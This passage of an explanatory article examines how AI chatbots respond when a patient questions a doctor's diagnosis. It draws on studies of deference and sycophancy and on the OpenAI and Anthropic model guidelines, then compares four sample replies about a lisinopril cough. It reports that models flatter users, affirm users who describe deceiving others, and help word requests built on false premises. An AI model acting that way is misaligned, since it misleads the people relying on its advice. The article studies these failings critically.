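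The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from an expert, ten from an algorithm and the true outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. One forecaster was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. This time most of the models leaned towards the algorithm. In a heart disease task, they bet on the algorithm 53% of the time and on the cardiologist 35%, although each was the better forecaster in half the trials.

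Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the chance that a model bet on the better forecaster in a typical task, calculated from the coefficients of their two regressions.

| | Expert was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
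| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

The newer models mostly followed the track record, and their remaining preference for algorithms fell just short of statistical significance. Their average stated trust in experts and algorithms was now about equal, but every model rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict.

A client can almost never give a chatbot ten of the doctor's past diagnoses with their outcomes. Without that record, the model has little to go on except a job title and whatever general tendency it picked up in training, and that tendency shifted in about a year and a half. The models in these tests were also judging two outsiders, while a model that disagrees with a doctor is comparing the doctor's answer with its own and may behave differently.

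### When the model has only the client's account

Models also tend to agree with the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026) compared how 11 models and people responded to users' accounts of their own behaviour. The models affirmed the users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

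A complaint about a doctor resembles those conflicts, because one party tells the story and the other is absent. Sycophancy would lead a model to side with the client, while deference would lead it to side with the doctor, and the client's wording may determine which is stronger. One patient might write "my doctor brushed me off and said it's just a virus", and another "my consultant, who has treated me for years, is sure it's a virus". Both messages report the same diagnosis and give no other information about the illness, but a model could easily side with the first patient and with the second patient's consultant. ChatGPT Health changed its advice in some borderline cases merely because friends or family thought the symptoms were minor.

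The client also tends to pass on the doctor's conclusion without the reasoning. A doctor may have considered a drug side effect and ruled it out based on the dates in the record, while the client remembers only the word "virus". A model will side with the client too readily if it treats the missing reasons as a sign that the doctor had none, but assuming that good reasons must exist will make it defer too readily to the doctor.

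A client's question sometimes assumes that the professional is wrong. A patient might ask, for example, how to confront her doctor about a side effect the doctor missed. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) tested five LLMs with requests to write something based on a false premise, such as that a brand-name drug and its generic version were different medicines. The models complied up to 100% of the time, even when they could identify the two as the same drug. A chatbot that treats the patient's question the same way will help her word the accusation without checking whether it is true.

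A model could reduce these problems by asking what the doctor examined, what the doctor said about other causes and when the symptoms began. The answers would still come from the client, but they would at least be evidence about the illness.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has reorganised the rules around a set of values that include honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and that care includes following relevant professional norms.

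OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment" and risks "paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may raise information and consequences that the user has overlooked, but it should leave the decision to the user. In a medical dispute, this counts against hiding a possible side effect to keep a patient on the doctor's plan, and against pushing the patient to overrule the doctor.

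Earlier versions had similar aims. OpenAI (2025) said a model could limit the harm from its mistakes by expressing uncertainty and by "providing users with the information they need to make their own informed decisions". According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version also had a rule headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Telling a patient that a drug often causes coughs is clearly information, but saying it caused their cough is close to a diagnosis.

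That version made expressing uncertainty a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, which a conversation's context can override. The rule against sycophancy ranked one level higher. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A question that assumes a doctor has missed something would be a natural test of that guidance.

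In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It lists "disagreeing with experts" as one part of seeking the truth that can take courage, and it wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even where this conflicts with official scientific bodies. Anthropic also wants Claude to give frank advice on medical, legal and financial problems instead of being defensively cautious, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

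Both companies' principles rule out telling a patient that the doctor is right when the model disagrees and suspects a drug side effect, because that would be dishonest. The principles do not specify how firmly the model should state its suspicion, or how much it should say about what the doctor may know. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases.

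Published rules also describe what a company is aiming for. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec "a north star" and present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reports that on the day of the October revision, OpenAI also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to use less flattery. The update applied to the free and cheapest plans but did not change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

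### Four replies about a cough

Suppose a patient started taking lisinopril in the autumn and caught a cold around the same time. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure drug. The patient has now had a dry cough for five weeks. The doctor blames the virus, and the patient asks a chatbot for a second opinion.

Both explanations are reasonable. A cough can last for weeks after a virus. ACE inhibitors often cause a dry cough too, which can start weeks or months after the first tablet and usually fades within weeks of stopping. Suppose the chatbot considers the drug somewhat more likely. It could simply assert its view:

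> Your cough is most likely a side effect of lisinopril. ACE inhibitors are well known for causing a dry cough. A different type of blood pressure drug should solve the problem.

This reply is short enough to remember and gives the patient a specific, useful idea that the doctor may not have mentioned. In disputed cases, AI advice is sometimes better than the doctor's, as reviewers judged it to be for urinary complaints at the Cedars-Sinai clinic, and patients lose that benefit if the chatbot withholds its view.

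The danger is that the patient stops taking the tablets. The reply doesn't advise this, but it names the drug as the problem and doesn't mention the risk of stopping. Suppose 100 patients receive this reply and the drug is causing the cough in 60 of them. If ten stop their tablets on their own, about six will be right about the cause, but all ten will have untreated high blood pressure. The reply is also worded just as confidently in all 100 cases, and lay people often follow a confident explanation when it is wrong.

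The chatbot could instead defer to the doctor:

> Your doctor has examined you and knows your medical history, so I would trust their explanation. A cough after a virus can easily last for several weeks.

A doctor can listen to the patient's chest, check when the prescription began and answer for a mistake. If the chatbot defers to the doctor, the patient also stays on the medicine. The chatbot's suspicion may be worth little if the doctor has already ruled out the drug as the cause of the symptoms. A policy of deference protects patients from many bad suggestions by weaker models.

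However, the chatbot's view has not changed, so the reply misleads the patient. The patient will probably count the reply as a second opinion in the doctor's favour, even though the chatbot would have agreed with any conclusion the doctor reached. In the earlier calculation, a model that always agrees leaves the chance that the doctor is right at 80%. If the doctor never thought of the drug, 60 of the 100 patients will keep coughing and have no reason to ask about it.

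A general disclaimer commits the chatbot to neither explanation:

> A dry cough can have many causes, including viruses, allergies, acid reflux and some medicines. I am an AI and cannot diagnose you, so I suggest speaking to your doctor.

Every sentence of this reply is true, and none implies knowledge the chatbot lacks. The reply is also hard to misuse. Its last sentence could be the most valuable part for a patient who has not yet seen a clinician. A company with millions of users may also prefer a reply that works tolerably for all of them and leads to few lawsuits.

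This patient has already spoken to a doctor, and the reply gives them nothing new to say at a second appointment. It mentions only "some medicines", without naming lisinopril as one of the most likely causes. The chatbot would also give the same warning if it were 95% sure, so the patient cannot tell this suspicion from a remote possibility.

A conditional account takes longer:

> I think lisinopril is slightly more likely than the virus to be causing your cough, perhaps 60% to 40%, because a dry cough is a common side effect. Your doctor may know things that I don't, such as how your chest sounds and why they chose this drug. The dates could help settle it, since a cough that began before your first tablet wasn't started by the drug, and one that began before your cold wasn't started by the virus. This doesn't sound urgent, but I'd contact the surgery in the next few days to ask whether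 lisinopril could be the cause and whether another drug would suit you. I'd keep taking the tablets unless a doctor tells you to stop, because your blood pressure could rise without them and they may also be protecting your heart or kidneys. If your face, lips or tongue swell or you have trouble breathing, you need emergency help.

The main argument for this reply is that the patient does not have to decide which adviser is right. They can look up two dates and take a question to the person who controls the prescription, much as the patient with gum disease in Ding and Wang's interviews asked the dentist about irrigation. If the dates show that the cough is older than the prescription, the patient can drop the chatbot's theory without any medical training. Explanations seem to help lay people most when they can check the reasoning themselves, and here the patient can check part of it.

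The reply doesn't suggest switching drugs just to see what happens, because the result would be hard to interpret. A cough left over from a virus would probably fade in the same few weeks, making it look as if the switch had worked. If the cough stopped after a switch and came back when the patient restarted lisinopril, that would be much better evidence that the drug was the cause, but only the doctor can decide whether the test is worth doing.

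The 60% in the conditional reply adds false precision to a guess if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, and the surrounding modesty may make the guess more persuasive. A model could also include the same respectful sentence about what the doctor may know in every conversation, which would make it no more informative than a disclaimer. The reply is about five times as long as the others, so some patients will miss the warning about the tablets. It also depends on the patient being able to reach the doctor again easily, and it takes up the doctor's time in the 40 cases where the virus was the cause.

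In an emergency, such as a swelling tongue, the chatbot should tell the patient to call an ambulance before discussing probabilities or what the doctor might know. A conditional reply suits this cough because waiting a few days carries little risk and the patient can find out the facts that could settle the dispute.

### Preparing the patient for the next appointment

Orson Xu, who led the skin diagnosis experiment, has proposed something close to the conditional reply. He told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes say clearly, "You should not rely heavily on this answer". He thinks patients should be able to tell the doctor what they have noticed and learned, what is still uncertain and what they want to discuss, rather than arrive announcing the AI's verdict. The AI would then be a "bridge into the doctor–patient relationship rather than a competing authority".

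This could also help the doctor. A patient who brings two dates and a question about the cough has already done part of the work of finding its cause. If the patient instead arrives convinced that lisinopril is to blame, and is wrong, the doctor has to change the patient's mind as well as find the cause.

Xu's experiment tested explanations of a diagnosis, not this proposal that the AI prepare questions for patients. Wrong explanations made lay people less accurate. Prepared questions might avoid that harm, or patients might infer the AI's verdict from the questions, as anyone who arrives with a question about lisinopril would.

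The proposal also barely covers patients who have already had the appointment. They need to know whether the disagreement is worth a second visit, which depends on the chatbot's estimate of how likely the drug is to be the cause and on how much harm waiting could do. An AI that held back its own view to avoid competing with the doctor would leave both out. Many people who ask an AI about their health never see a professional afterwards, so an answer useful only in a consulting room would not help them.

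### Evidence for each part of the conditional reply

Researchers have tested some ingredients of the conditional reply, mostly one at a time and on other questions.

| Part of the reply | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Its view and its confidence | Several experiments, with mixed effects on people's accuracy |
| What the doctor may know | No direct test known |
| What would settle the matter | Physicians have rated some similar answers as safe, but patients' reactions are untested |
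| How urgent the problem is | Tests of models' accuracy, and one large experiment with lay people |
| Why not to stop the drug alone | No direct test known |
| What to ask the doctor | Interviews with patients, but no experiment |

The evidence gives only limited support for stating confidence as "60% to 40%", because some people misread percentages and several displays of uncertainty did not improve accuracy. In Bean's experiment, people who used an LLM judged urgency no better than the control group. Even correct advice about urgency does not help if the patient overlooks it, or if the chatbot gives different advice to someone who describes the same symptoms in different words.

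The warning about stopping the tablets probably matters most for safety, but it is among the parts with the least evidence. It could work as intended, but it could also alarm a patient who had never considered stopping, or fail because the patient has already decided the drug is harmful. The suggested question has slightly more evidence, since some of Ding and Wang's interviewees used an AI's suggestion to open a discussion with their doctor. Those patients chose to raise the subject, so their experience does not show how many others would do so after reading a suggested question.

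To find out whether the whole reply works, researchers could randomly assign one of the four replies to people with a doctor's diagnosis, using cases where the true cause is known and the chatbot is sometimes wrong. They would need to count how many people asked the doctor about the drug and how many stopped taking it, with separate counts for when the chatbot's suggestion was right and when it was wrong. They should also test a version of the assertive reply that is as long as the conditional one, because length alone can make people more confident in an answer.
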